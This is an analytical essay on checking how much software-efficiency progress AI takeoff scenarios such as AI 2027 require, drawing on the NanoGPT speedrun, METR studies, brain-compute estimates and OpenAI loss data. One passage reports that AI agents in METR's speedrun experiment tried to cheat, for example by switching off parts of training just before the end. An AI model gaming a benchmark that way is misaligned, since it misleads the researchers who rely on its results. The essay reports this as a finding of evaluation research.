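Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, had Claude label each record with the type of innovation that best described it, then spot-checked the results. Changes to the architecture, such as new activation functions and extra connections between layers, contributed the most, ahead of categories such as better optimizers. He also estimated how many operations each record run used. Everything other than using fewer operations contributed only about 1.1× to the speedup. This includes keeping the chips busier, for which the starting code was already highly optimized. Because almost all of the speedup came from using fewer operations, the speedrun is a good example of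 what an auditor would count as an efficiency gain.

But Gundlach estimates a rate of only 1.6× a year, because he treats the contest as a proxy for progress since GPT-2 and spreads a gain of about 30× over the seven years from 2019 to 2026. The contestants started from a model similar to GPT-2, so they could use years of published research that the starting recipe did not include. The higher rate describes how fast they worked through old and new ideas together, while the lower rate is closer to how fast the field produced those ideas.

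Gundlach's speedrun rate of 1.6× a year is close to the rate that his experiments with older methods implied for training runs of about 10¹⁸ FLOP. He calls the match suspiciously close, and it doesn't hold for shorter periods. From 2019 to 2023, his experiments give a total gain of 2.85×, while the speedrun rate implies 6.77×. Better data, which the contest excludes, might raise the speedrun's total gain to around 300×, or 2.2× a year, but he considers that factor hard to interpret.

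The gains may not carry over to frontier models. Some of the tricks work only at one scale, such as learning-rate settings tuned for this particular model. The contest's founder, Keller Jordan, has acknowledged that some of the innovations are unlikely to scale. The contestants may also have fitted their methods too closely to a single target. Gundlach found slightly smaller gains for a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which suggests that many of the improvements survive a tenfold increase in size. The step to a frontier model is much larger, since training Grok 4 took about two billion times as much compute as a record run in the contest.

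The contest also makes research unusually easy, because a contestant can test an idea on the complete task within minutes. A company can't repeat a months-long training run for every idea. The speedrun shows how fast efficiency can improve on fixed hardware when full-scale experiments take little compute, which is the condition least likely to hold at the frontier if the stock of chips is fixed.

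### What AI agents added to the speedrun

METR used the contest to compare AI researchers with human ones. It proposed a measure called the expenditure horizon, the budget at which an AI and a human achieve the same improvement. The AI is better value below that budget, and the human is better value above it. The budget covers human labor, running the AI and the chips for experiments.

METR concluded from interviews with two leading contestants and estimates by an AI model that people need about 16 hours of work for each 1% speedup, or roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour. The figure is very uncertain, partly because most of the work goes into ideas that fail.

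METR then gave six AI models a budget of up to $10,000 per run and had them start from the record of March 2026. The apparent gains from GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 improved the record by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%, compared with about 4% for $10,000 of human effort. The models' expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. METR estimates that the human effort in the contest cost $250,000 in total.

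The contest's maintainer thought that about 70% of the AIs' ideas were usable in principle, but most of them only adjusted parameters. The models also tried to cheat, for example by switching off parts of training just before the end. These results are much less impressive than a 52× speedup on Anthropic's training-code test, probably in part because the agents started from code that people had already improved 78 times.

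METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5, which could do much better. The experiment also measured AI working alone, while most AI research combines people and AI. A small expenditure horizon is therefore compatible with the doubling METR found at Anthropic, where AI mainly assisted human researchers.

### How strong the loop is

Naam argues that the self-improvement loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. If this claim were about *r*, the returns to software research, it would imply a value of 0.1 to 0.2, well below the lowest published ranges. It is more plausible as a description of today's loop, in which people still do much of the work.

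Naam's most useful evidence comes from OpenAI's data on its own research tasks. On tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, OpenAI's models succeeded without human help only 86% of the time. Naam estimates that they succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 15 minutes. Benchmarks suggest that models can reach the same success rate on much longer tasks. METR's estimate for Claude Mythos Preview is three hours, and Naam extrapolates from capability scores to about four hours for GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI 2027* implied about 11 hours for July 2026, which is 44 times Naam's estimate from the OpenAI data.

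Naam acknowledges that the tasks aren't the same. OpenAI's measure is also stricter than a measure of speed needs to be, because an AI that needs one correction during a three-hour task may still save a researcher most of that time. The data are therefore stronger evidence against imminent full automation than against a twofold speedup. OpenAI's results in July were about the same as the average for the first seven months of the year, which is harder to reconcile with rapid acceleration. Researchers may have given the newer models harder tasks of the same length, but the published data don't show whether they did.

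METR's study appeared after Naam's essay and weakens part of his case, since it found a large acceleration and no strong sign of diminishing returns. The study doesn't show that the loop can keep accelerating on its own, because Anthropic added staff and chips during the same period. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, finds Naam's argument cogent but notes that it rests on many assumptions. Naam says that he could be wrong and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress.

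## How much room efficiency gains have left

A progress multiplier describes how fast software improves, but a scenario can also require more total improvement than is possible. The takeoff in *AI 2027*, for example, requires 118 years of human research. If software improved by half an order of magnitude in each of those years, the rate Aschenbrenner assumes for recent progress, efficiency would rise by 59 orders of magnitude. The company could then repeat Agent-2's 2×10²⁸ FLOP training with far less than one operation.

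So most of those years must bring much smaller gains than a year does now. Kokotajlo and Lifland's estimates imply an *r* of about 4, which gives a total gain of about 20,000×, or 4.3 orders of magnitude. Arithmetic alone can't rule out a gain of that size, so an auditor needs some idea of how efficient software could become.

### Learning as cheaply as a person

In a paper for Forethought, Davidson and Houlden start from the computation a person uses to learn. They assume the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. Thirty years is about 10⁹ seconds, so a person needs about 10²⁴ FLOP to become an expert. Agent-2's training takes 20,000 times as much. If the takeoff's whole gain went into reducing training computation, AI would end up needing about as much computation to learn as people do.

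The figure for the brain is very uncertain. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, based on how neurons work. He thinks matching the brain is unlikely to take more than 10²¹.

| Brain, operations per second | 30 years of learning | Agent-2's training compared with a person's |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 10²² FLOP | 2,000,000× |
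| 10¹⁴ | 10²³ FLOP | 200,000× |
| 10¹⁵ | 10²⁴ FLOP | 20,000× |
| 10¹⁶ | 10²⁵ FLOP | 2,000× |
| 10¹⁷ | 10²⁶ FLOP | 200× |
| 10²¹ | 10³⁰ FLOP | 0.02× |

At 10¹⁷, a gain of 20,000× would make AI a hundred times more efficient at learning than a person. At 10²¹, AI would already learn more efficiently than a person, so the comparison could not be used to estimate how much room is left.

The calculation also leaves out evolution, which shaped the brain before the person started learning. The human genome can pass on at most about 750 megabytes, since it has about 3 billion base pairs that can each carry at most 2 bits. Dean's 10-trillion-parameter model takes up 5 terabytes, more than 6,000 times as much. People therefore can't have inherited as much knowledge as such a model can hold, but they could have inherited an excellent learning algorithm. An algorithm only has to be found once, and AI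 companies don't count their own research as training compute either. So leaving out evolution doesn't make learning with little compute look more possible than it is, but it may hide how long it would take to find such an algorithm.

A person uses 10²⁴ FLOP to become an expert in one or two fields, while a language model learns something about nearly all of them. Some of the model's training compute therefore goes to knowledge that an AI researcher may not need, so the real gap in learning efficiency is probably smaller than 20,000×. How much smaller is unclear, since broad knowledge may also help with research.

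The company can also copy its model. Agent-2's training compute, divided among the 300,000 copies that Dean expects in early 2027, comes to 7×10²² FLOP each, less than a tenth of what a person uses. But copying the model doesn't reduce the compute needed to train it.

The comparison is more useful for defending a scenario than for attacking it. If the figure of 10¹⁵ is about right, human brains already learn to do research with 10²⁴ FLOP, so an auditor can't dismiss a gain of four orders of magnitude as impossible in principle. Nor can the auditor dismiss a gain of six orders, because nothing suggests that the brain is the most efficient learner possible.

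### Beyond the brain

Davidson and Houlden try to estimate how far software could improve before it reaches what they call effective limits. They start from an AI that can take over all AI research, and assume that training it takes 10²⁸ FLOP. That is four orders of magnitude more than a person uses, and they widen this estimate to between two and six. Carlsmith's range for the brain's computing power would produce the same spread by itself, even if the compute for the training run were known exactly.

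They then list ways in which an ideal learner could improve on a person:

| Advantage over human learning | Estimated gain |
|---|---|
| Enough data for the size of the network | 10–100,000× |
| Studying only relevant material | 3–10× |
| Better teaching material | 3–300× |
| No biological constraints on the algorithm | 3–100× |
| Combining the traits of the most able people | 3–10× |
| A fundamentally better learning algorithm | 3–30× |
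| Sharing information directly between copies | 3–10× |

These multiply to give 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Davidson and Houlden lower the upper end to 10, because 14 seems extremely high to them and some gains may overlap. Adding the 2 to 6 orders needed to match human learning gives a total of 6 to 16.

The largest item comes from applying the Chinchilla rule to the brain. The rule recommends about 20 tokens of data per parameter. The brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses but takes in only about 10⁹ pieces of data in 30 years, counting one per second. Under the rule, it should have about two million times as much data. If the Chinchilla results extrapolate this far, a better balance of size and data would match the brain's performance with 4.5 orders of magnitude less computation.

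Taken literally, this means about 3×10¹⁹ FLOP would be enough to match a person. That is only three times the largest training runs in Patel and Han's experiments with small models, and nobody would expect a model of that kind to do research. The brain evidently learns much more from each piece of data than the Chinchilla formula predicts. Davidson and Houlden acknowledge that the brain may follow a completely different rule, and they give this item a wide range. Removing the item would only lower the total from 6–16 orders of magnitude to about 5–15, because they had already cut the upper end.

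The other items have even less evidence to support them. In the online discussion of Forethought's paper, one reader asked why a fundamentally better learning algorithm should give 3× to 30× rather than 300× or 3 million. Davidson agreed that this item was "especially ungrounded". He had interviewed people with relevant expertise, asked them to guess the gains, and had others review the results. He maintained that the guesses still contain some information, since the interviews might have turned up no large improvements. That is a fair reason to take the possibility of large gains seriously, but it doesn't justify trusting the upper end of the range.

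Physics doesn't provide a better limit on algorithmic gains. Davidson roughly estimates that ordinary computers could perform at most about a million times as many operations per joule as the brain, because erasing information takes a minimum amount of energy. That estimate doesn't limit how far better algorithms could reduce the number of operations learning requires.

The limit on efficiency gains also depends on how a company uses them. Davidson and Houlden's limits apply to building a better AI with the same computation. Building the same AI with less computation has a much stricter limit, because training a model must take more computation than running it once. A 10-trillion-parameter model needs about 2×10¹³ operations to process one token, 15 orders of magnitude fewer than Agent-2's training. No software improvement could reduce the training computation by more than that, and the true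 maximum reduction must be far smaller.

Historical evidence mostly concerns this second use. Epoch AI had found that the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by about a factor of 100, but it was not confident in any examples of much larger gains. Davidson and Houlden first treated this as a reason to doubt that very large gains were possible. Davidson accepted that the argument was weaker than he had thought after another reader pointed out that the limits on building better AIs could be further away.

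A limit can slow progress long before software reaches it. In Davidson and Houlden's model, *r* falls steadily from its starting value to zero at the limit. Their median values are a starting *r* of 1.2 and a distance to the limit of 11 orders of magnitude. With these values, *r* drops below 1 after a gain of about 70×, and progress then begins to slow. They warn that the decline may not be steady. Returns might stay high until software is close to the limit, or worsen much earlier because further gains require experiments too large for the company's chips.

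The distance to the limit matters most for the longest explosions. Davidson reran the simulation with the upper end of the estimated limit at 16 orders of magnitude beyond the brain instead of 10. The chance of three years of progress in one year barely changed, while the chance of ten years in one rose from roughly 15% to about 25%. An auditor checking a thousandfold gain can therefore mostly ignore the dispute about the upper end.

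*AI 2027* may need a much larger gain, because Dean describes its software as "nearing the limits of intelligence" by the end of 2027. If those limits are at least six orders of magnitude away when AI takes over the research, efficiency has to improve about a millionfold in nine months. The 20,000× gain implied by an *r* of 4 would be too small by a factor of about 50. Either the limits are closer than Davidson and Houlden think, or Dean's description requires far more software progress than the takeoff forecast provides. This is evidence against his description, but the estimates involve too much guesswork to refute it.

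### How small a capable model can be

The scenario also requires that its models can shrink from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion. A smaller model can store less knowledge, and researchers have measured how much factual knowledge a model of a given size can hold.

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) describes experiments in which models learned controlled collections of simple facts, such as the capital of the United States. The models could store at most 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, and they could still store that much when each parameter was compressed to 8 bits. At that rate, a model with 7 billion parameters can hold 14 billion bits, which the paper estimates is more than the English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) cites another estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

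At 2 bits per parameter, Dean's large model could store 20 trillion bits and his small one 4 trillion. The small model could still store almost 300 times as much as the 7-billion-parameter model. It would have to lose some of the large model's knowledge only if that knowledge filled more than a fifth of the large model's capacity.

Tests of real models suggest that shrinking a model reduces how many facts it knows. Li compiled 1,400 questions about facts that a model can't work out by reasoning, ranging from famous facts to the specialty of a computer scientist with a few dozen citations. Across 93 open-weight models, accuracy rose by about 16 percentage points for every tenfold increase in parameters. A model with a fifth as many parameters should therefore score about 11 points lower.

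Newer methods haven't reduced this loss. Li compared 100 open-weight models released between September 2023 and June 2026 and found that, at a given size, accuracy rose by only 0.13 points a month, with a 95% interval of −0.04 to 0.33. Over the same years, scores on GPQA Diamond, which depends more on reasoning, rose by about 2 points a month at a given size. Even at the top of Li's interval, nine months of progress would recover only 3 of the 11 points, so the superintelligence at the end of 2027 would probably be less accurate on obscure facts than the superhuman coder it replaced.

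Li produced the first version of the paper with AI agents in about four days, and it had serious flaws. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, an independent replication, found a scoring error and classed about 9% of the questions as ambiguous or wrong. Correcting these problems reduced the paper's estimate of GPT-5.5's size from about 10 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, and Li conceded that the method couldn't reliably estimate the size of closed models. But the lack of improvement over time held up in every check, including comparisons within a single company or model family.

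A model that answers a question wrongly may also still have the fact stored. Google Research's *Empty shelves or lost keys?* attributes many factual errors by frontier models to failures to recall stored facts. Better recall could make a small model more accurate without giving it more capacity, though Li's results show little sign of this in open models so far.

Losing some facts would not weaken the scenario much, because an AI researcher can look them up. It can't look up skills that way, but the limit of 2 bits per parameter applies to facts, not skills. The improvement on GPQA Diamond suggests that better training can fit more reasoning ability into the same number of parameters, though nobody knows how much more.

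The test is weaker still because Dean measures a model's size by what it costs to run. A mixture-of-experts model that costs as much to run as an ordinary 2-trillion-parameter model could have many more parameters in total. Li found that total parameters predict a mixture-of-experts model's knowledge better than the number it uses for each token. The company could therefore make its model five times cheaper to run and lose less knowledge than a fivefold cut in total size would imply.

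The brain provides a rough check on how much computation thinking requires. If human thought runs at about 10 tokens a second, as Dean's figures imply, his 10-trillion-parameter model needs about 2×10¹⁴ operations a second to think at human speed, and the 2-trillion-parameter model needs 4×10¹³. The smaller figure is a twenty-fifth of the 10¹⁵ that Davidson and Houlden assume for the brain. A superintelligence that needs so little computation would be remarkable, but the figure is within Carlsmith's range for the brain, so an auditor can't call it impossible.

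Storage is the only limit here firm enough to reject a scenario. Dean's models use 4 bits for each parameter, and no training method can store more than 4 bits of information in each one. A model with 10 billion such parameters could hold at most 40 billion bits, so it could not keep everything from a 10-trillion-parameter model that had stored 20 trillion bits. *AI 2027* claims only a fivefold reduction, which is well within the limit. For the scenario's total efficiency gain, an auditor has only Davidson and Houlden's list of guesses and the comparison with people. These make a gain of four orders of magnitude easier to believe than one of ten, but neither provides a number above which a scenario must be false.

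## Checking a scenario's software claim with numbers

Without a firm upper limit on efficiency gains, an auditor can still calculate how much software progress a scenario needs and compare it with what researchers have measured. The check has five steps:

1. Take the growth of physical training compute from a forecast of chip supply, such as Dean's, and leave it alone afterward.
2. Divide the growth in effective compute that the story needs by this physical growth. The result is the efficiency gain that software has to supply.
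3. Convert that gain to a yearly rate and compare it with the measured range.
4. Calculate how many times faster than normal software would have to improve.
5. Estimate how much experiment compute the company would have for each normal year's worth of progress, and list the signs that should appear early if the claim is true.

Yearly gains multiply, so the fourth step uses logarithms:

acceleration = log(efficiency gain needed) / (years × log(gain in a normal year))

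The story in the earlier example requires 1,000 times today's effective compute in two years. With hardware growing 3.4× a year, software efficiency has to improve 86× in that time. If it normally improves 3× a year, it would improve only 9× in two years, so software progress has to run about twice as fast as normal. If it normally improves 10× a year, the story requires no acceleration.

The first step should use training compute. An auditor who uses a company's total compute, which can grow much faster, will underestimate the software gains the scenario requires.

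### Five orders of magnitude in a year

In Aschenbrenner's scenario, automated researchers fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year, an efficiency gain of 100,000×. This figure covers algorithms alone, so new chips account for none of it. If it covered effective compute instead, hardware growth of 3.4× would lower the software gain only to about 29,000×, or 4.5 orders of magnitude.

Nobody has measured anything close to this. The highest central estimate of past progress is about 60× a year, and the widest published interval ends at 400×. The claim therefore depends on how much AI could accelerate software progress, and the answer depends heavily on the normal rate. The table uses the 2024 estimate of about 3× a year, Ho's best guess of 10×, and the top of his interval. The last column is based on the company in *AI 2027*, which can perform about 10²⁸ FLOP of experiments a year at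 the start of 2027.

| Efficiency gain in a normal year | Acceleration needed | Time for a normal year's progress | Experiment compute in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | about 10× | 35 days | 1×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10× | 5× | 73 days | 2×10²⁷ FLOP |
| 50× | about 3× | 124 days | 3.4×10²⁷ FLOP |

The faster software already improves, the less acceleration the claim requires. An auditor who can't rule out current progress of 50× a year can't say that the scenario needs an acceleration of more than about 3×, which is near the top of the range consistent with METR's data from Anthropic for today's AI. Someone who thinks that a fixed stock of chips limits research to 6× its current pace would have to reject Aschenbrenner's claim in the first row but could accept it in the second. Uncertainty about past progress, which also dominates Tadepalli's results, therefore makes the scenario harder to reject.

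An auditor can test a scenario's claimed rate of efficiency improvement by applying it to models that already exist. GPT-4 took about 2×10²⁵ FLOP to train. If efficiency had improved 50× a year since its release in March 2023, matching it three years later would have taken only 1.6×10²⁰ FLOP, which a single H100 can perform in less than six days. No published model comes close to matching GPT-4 with so little compute. At 10× a year, matching it would have taken about a week on 100 H100s, and at 3× a year, about a week on 3,700. The test isn't conclusive, because some methods save much more compute in large runs than in small ones. But an author who relies on 50× a year should have to explain why no one has published a GPT-4-level model trained on one H100 in a week.

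From the last column, the auditor can work out how the company would have to do its research. In the first row, all the experiments behind a normal year's progress use about 5% of the 2×10²⁸ FLOP used to train the company's best model. Five tests at 1% of full scale would use all of that compute. Josephson and his colleagues found that the largest past advances took a lot of compute to develop and validate. If future advances are similar, the company would have to make its progress with very few serious attempts.

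Even this comparison is favorable to the scenario, because it assumes a fixed number of chips in a normal year, whereas in the past companies had more chips for experiments every year. If experiment compute grew by half an order of magnitude annually, a normal decade of research would use almost 90,000 times as much compute as the automated researchers would have in one year at the starting level. They wouldn't necessarily need to learn 90,000 times as much from each operation, since more efficient software would also let many experiments run on less compute, but an auditor should ask which experiments those are and how much less compute they would need.

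### The takeoff in AI 2027

The first step is easy for *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and Lifland hold training compute fixed in their takeoff forecast. The second step fails because they don't say how much effective compute a superintelligence would need. They say only that human researchers would take 118 years to get from the superhuman coder to superintelligence.

An auditor could try to convert those years into an efficiency gain using the returns to software research, *r*. The story's nine-month takeoff raises accumulated research almost twelvefold, which gives a gain of about 20,000× if *r* is 4 and about 20× if *r* is 1.2.

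| Efficiency gain in a normal year | Acceleration needed for 20,000× | Acceleration needed for 20× |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 12× | 3.6× |
| 10× | 5.7× | 1.7× |
| 50× | 3.4× | 1.0× |

The forecast fits 118 years of progress into nine months, an average acceleration of about 157×. None of the converted figures is close to that. The figure in the bottom right corner implies that the step from a superhuman coder to superintelligence takes nine months of ordinary progress. An auditor who gets that result should doubt the conversion before drawing any conclusion about superintelligence.

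The conversion fails because a human-only year has no fixed value in FLOP. In Kokotajlo and Lifland's model, each doubling of accumulated research multiplies the value of an AI's research labor by a fixed amount. They estimate that going from an automated median researcher to a superhuman one takes 5 human-only years, or about 0.6 doublings. Their survey suggests that this improvement in talent makes progress about five times faster, which, combined with the 0.6 doublings, gives an *r* of about 4. The 20,000× is therefore a gain in the value of the AI's labor. To convert it into a reduction in training compute, the auditor would need to know how much more compute it takes to make an AI researcher twice as valuable, and nobody has measured that.

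FLOP may not be the right unit for much of the forecast. In two of Kokotajlo and Lifland's cases for the first gap, the obstacle is a lack of suitable training environments or a scientific problem, and a company could solve either without reducing the compute needed for training. An efficiency gain would measure the size of the problem only in the case where the missing skills take too much compute to train. For that case, an auditor could reasonably ask Kokotajlo and Lifland how many FLOP the training would take with the methods of March 2027.

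The fifth step still works, because it needs only the progress multiplier and the number of chips for experiments. Late in 2027, when the multiplier is 250, the company's 5 million H100-equivalents for experiments can perform about 2×10²⁶ FLOP in the time it takes to make a year's worth of progress. That is about half a percent of the 4×10²⁸ FLOP used for its best model by then. This compute figure is much more useful to debate than the 118 years.

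### A possible early sign

If efficiency rose steadily by five orders of magnitude over a year, it would rise 2.6× a month and about 18× a quarter. Within three months, the company should be able to reproduce its previous best model with about an eighteenth of the compute. The loss of its new models should also fall much faster than before, even if training runs don't grow.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published a record of this kind in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. It gives the log-perplexity (another name for loss) of the company's base models since GPT-3.5, meaning models that have been through pre-training only. Each model had to predict the same snapshot of OpenAI's code, which the company had kept out of the training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for METR, fitted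 two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, or seven times as fast.

That seven doesn't measure how much software progress accelerated. Loss falls both when a company trains larger models and when it finds better methods, and the series doesn't separate the two. The earlier period was also unusually slow. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, although they came out almost three years apart.

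In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) offers a simple explanation for the acceleration. OpenAI had failed to scale up pre-training for about two years. When it fixed the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of human research at once and use chips that had been waiting for a larger run. This fits the timing, but gw presents it as the default explanation, not as an established fact. OpenAI's own account is similar. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, a footnote in Pachocki's post attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only partly to automation.

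Even the improvement is hard to express in compute. GPT-4's loss on this test is about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began solving open problems in mathematics. If training could eventually remove all the loss, and loss fell with compute at the rate Gundlach and colleagues measured for their small transformers, the improvement would take about 7 times the effective compute. If loss fell half as steeply, it would take almost 50 times. OpenAI could work out the right figure from its scaling curves, but outsiders can't get it from the losses alone. Mowshowitz also mentions that the tokenizer changed between models, which the losses may not account for, and that Toby Ord is concerned that the graph's shape is an artifact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts Ord's concern, but OpenAI concedes that the test set is small.

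Anthropic may instead have accelerated simply because it got large-scale reasoning training to work a year after OpenAI did. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. If AI assistance were the cause, one might expect the leading company to have sped up twice, but the index doesn't show that. In *dprkay's Shortform*, forum user dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that a jump at Claude Mythos followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before also fits the data well.

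An auditor should therefore look for signs that don't depend on one company or one kind of test. Epoch AI found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, a set of programming tasks in which a model gets five attempts and no outside tools, and suggests that companies haven't aimed their recent reinforcement learning at such restricted conditions. A general rise in the efficiency of AI research should eventually improve results there too, while a new training method might not.

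### How earlier checks turned out

In 2025, a one-year retrospective on *Situational Awareness* compared Aschenbrenner's trends with public data up to June. It was able to check many of his hardware trends, and most of the figures were near his forecast. The four largest American cloud and internet companies planned to invest about $320 billion in 2025, against the roughly $300 billion his trend implied. Production of AI chips was on course for 12 to 16 million, near the bottom of his range of 15 to 20 million. AI's share of American electricity was between 2.3% and 2.9%, against about 3%, though this counted power that companies had contracted but not yet received. The largest training clusters were well below the forecast, with 100,000 to 150,000 chips instead of 300,000.

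For algorithms, the retrospective had to estimate the gains from published claims. It estimated 1.5× for better optimizers, 2× for mixture-of-experts models and 1.2× for better data, which multiply to about 3.5×. The most optimistic published numbers gave about 10×. It concluded that efficiency had improved by 0.4 to 0.8 orders of magnitude a year, in line with Aschenbrenner's figure of 0.5.

That conclusion depends on an arithmetic error. The retrospective spreads the gains over "the 15 months since GPT-4", but June 2025 was 27 months after GPT-4's release. Over 27 months, the gains come to 0.24 to 0.44 orders of magnitude a year, or 1.7× to 2.8×, and that whole range is below his trend.

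Correcting the dates still leaves the estimate unreliable. Gundlach and colleagues found in ablation experiments that gains measured one at a time often don't multiply. One reader of the retrospective warned that researchers often claim large savings from new optimizers, and that few of these reach a large training run. But the leading companies may have had better unpublished methods. The retrospective could confirm much of the hardware forecast, but for software it mostly showed that a rate near Aschenbrenner's was possible.

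The 2026 scorecard *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* calls his method of counting orders of magnitude "unusually well calibrated". The technical predictions it checks include power shortages, gas plants, models that think for longer, and the saturation of the GPQA Diamond benchmark, which took about 18 months. These predictions succeeded, but more training compute, better methods and longer reasoning all improved GPQA scores, so the result doesn't show whether he estimated each factor's contribution correctly.

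The AI Futures Project has also graded *AI 2027*. It put progress in 2025 at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later at "more like 75%". If the whole scenario ran at 65% speed from its publication in April 2025, the superhuman coder it places in March 2027 would arrive about a year late. At 75%, it would arrive about eight months late.

A single grade for the whole scenario can't test its software claim, because similar grades could reflect quite different rates of software progress. Suppose that hardware and software each account for half of the progress in the scenario, and that hardware arrived exactly on schedule. A grade of 65% would then mean that software progressed at 30% of its assumed pace, and a grade of 75% would mean 50%. If hardware had also fallen behind, the same grades would imply faster software progress.

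Naam grades *AI 2027* much lower. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, his piece from November 2026, compares the scenario's forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The length of real research tasks that OpenAI's models complete 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than *AI 2027* had projected, and the gap is widening. By his account, recent updates from the leaders of the AI Futures Project still point to a singularity fairly soon. His check is better suited to a scenario of automated research because it concerns actual research work. But task length depends on training compute, tools and how messy the tasks are, as well as on algorithmic efficiency. Of all these checks, only the retrospective tried to measure efficiency separately, using a list of guesses.

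### Data that would make the software term auditable

According to *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, experts disagree about an explosion mainly because they lack strong evidence. The companies already have some of the missing evidence, and some would cost surprisingly little to produce.

Davidson asks companies to publish his comparison at constant compute, which requires training an extra model with the newest methods on last year's compute budget. In his example, the extra model takes 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the compute used for the company's new flagship, which is a lot for a measurement. A company could avoid using most of that compute by extrapolating from smaller runs, but the result would then depend on the extrapolation.

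Independent researchers could repeat Gundlach and colleagues' ablation experiments at about 10²² FLOP, a scale that the original experiments reached only by extrapolation. Each run would take about a week on 50 H100s. A full set of experiments needs dozens of runs, including some with old methods that perform badly, which is too much for most university groups but would be a small project for a government laboratory. The results would replace the least certain part of the calculation with a measurement. At 10²⁴ FLOP, each run would need 5,000 chips for a week, and only a large company or a determined government is likely to use that much computing on obsolete recurrent networks.

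Companies could also report the compute they use after pre-training. Without that figure, an auditor may mistake a shift of compute between training stages for an efficiency gain. One total per model would be enough, as long as it included the compute used to generate synthetic data and a share of the compute used for any larger teacher model.

The most valuable number would be the rate of software progress at a large company while training compute stays flat. Patel and Han measured separate gains for public data and model recipes, which multiply to about 1.9× a year, in runs small enough for a single H100 to finish in about eight hours. If the largest models improved at the same rate, software progress would have to speed up about 18× to reach Aschenbrenner's five orders of magnitude. If they improved at 6× a year, it would have to speed up 6.4×. A company could settle much of the uncertainty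 about this rate by training a model of the same moderate size every quarter with its latest methods and reporting how the results improved.

OpenAI's loss figures help with this, but they come from runs of different sizes and leave out post-training. Mowshowitz wants Anthropic, Google and others to publish theirs anyway. Differences in tokenizers and training data make the numbers hard to compare between companies, but he is mainly interested in how each company's own models change over time. An auditor would want each loss published with the compute used in training.

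### Secrecy, gaming and security

Companies have a competitive reason to keep such data private. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes pre-training metrics as closely guarded trade secrets, and Pachocki admits that releasing them gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. He judged the need for shared safety measures to be more urgent. The objection is stronger for methods than for rates, because a statement that efficiency improved 2.5× in a year at constant compute doesn't reveal how the improvement was made.

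It would still help competitors, because a company that learns that a rival gained 10× knows such a gain is possible and may assign more people to look for it. Foreign governments could do the same, so this is a security problem as well as a commercial one. Companies could instead show the data to an outside evaluator in confidence, as Anthropic did with METR, but then the public has to trust conclusions it can't check. Mowshowitz quotes someone who strongly suspects that the unredacted version of METR's report already contains loss figures for Anthropic's models.

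Companies could also manipulate the numbers. An efficiency gain is measured against an older method, so a company can exaggerate its gain to impress investors by tuning the old method carelessly, or understate it to look safe by tuning the old method very well. An evaluator could prevent this by choosing the old recipe and running it independently. Manipulation would matter more under Pachocki's proposal that developers agree on limits, based partly on perplexity, that they won't cross until they can monitor their models better. A company near such a limit could shift effort from pre-training to post-training, which would keep improving its models without changing the measured loss.

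Publishing the rate of efficiency gains a year late would partly answer the secrecy and security objections, since a year-old rate is of limited use to a rival. It would still be good enough to set the base rate in the fourth step, where the difference between 3× and 50× a year matters most. But the whole takeoff in *AI 2027* lasts nine months, so figures published a year late would come out after superintelligence already existed.
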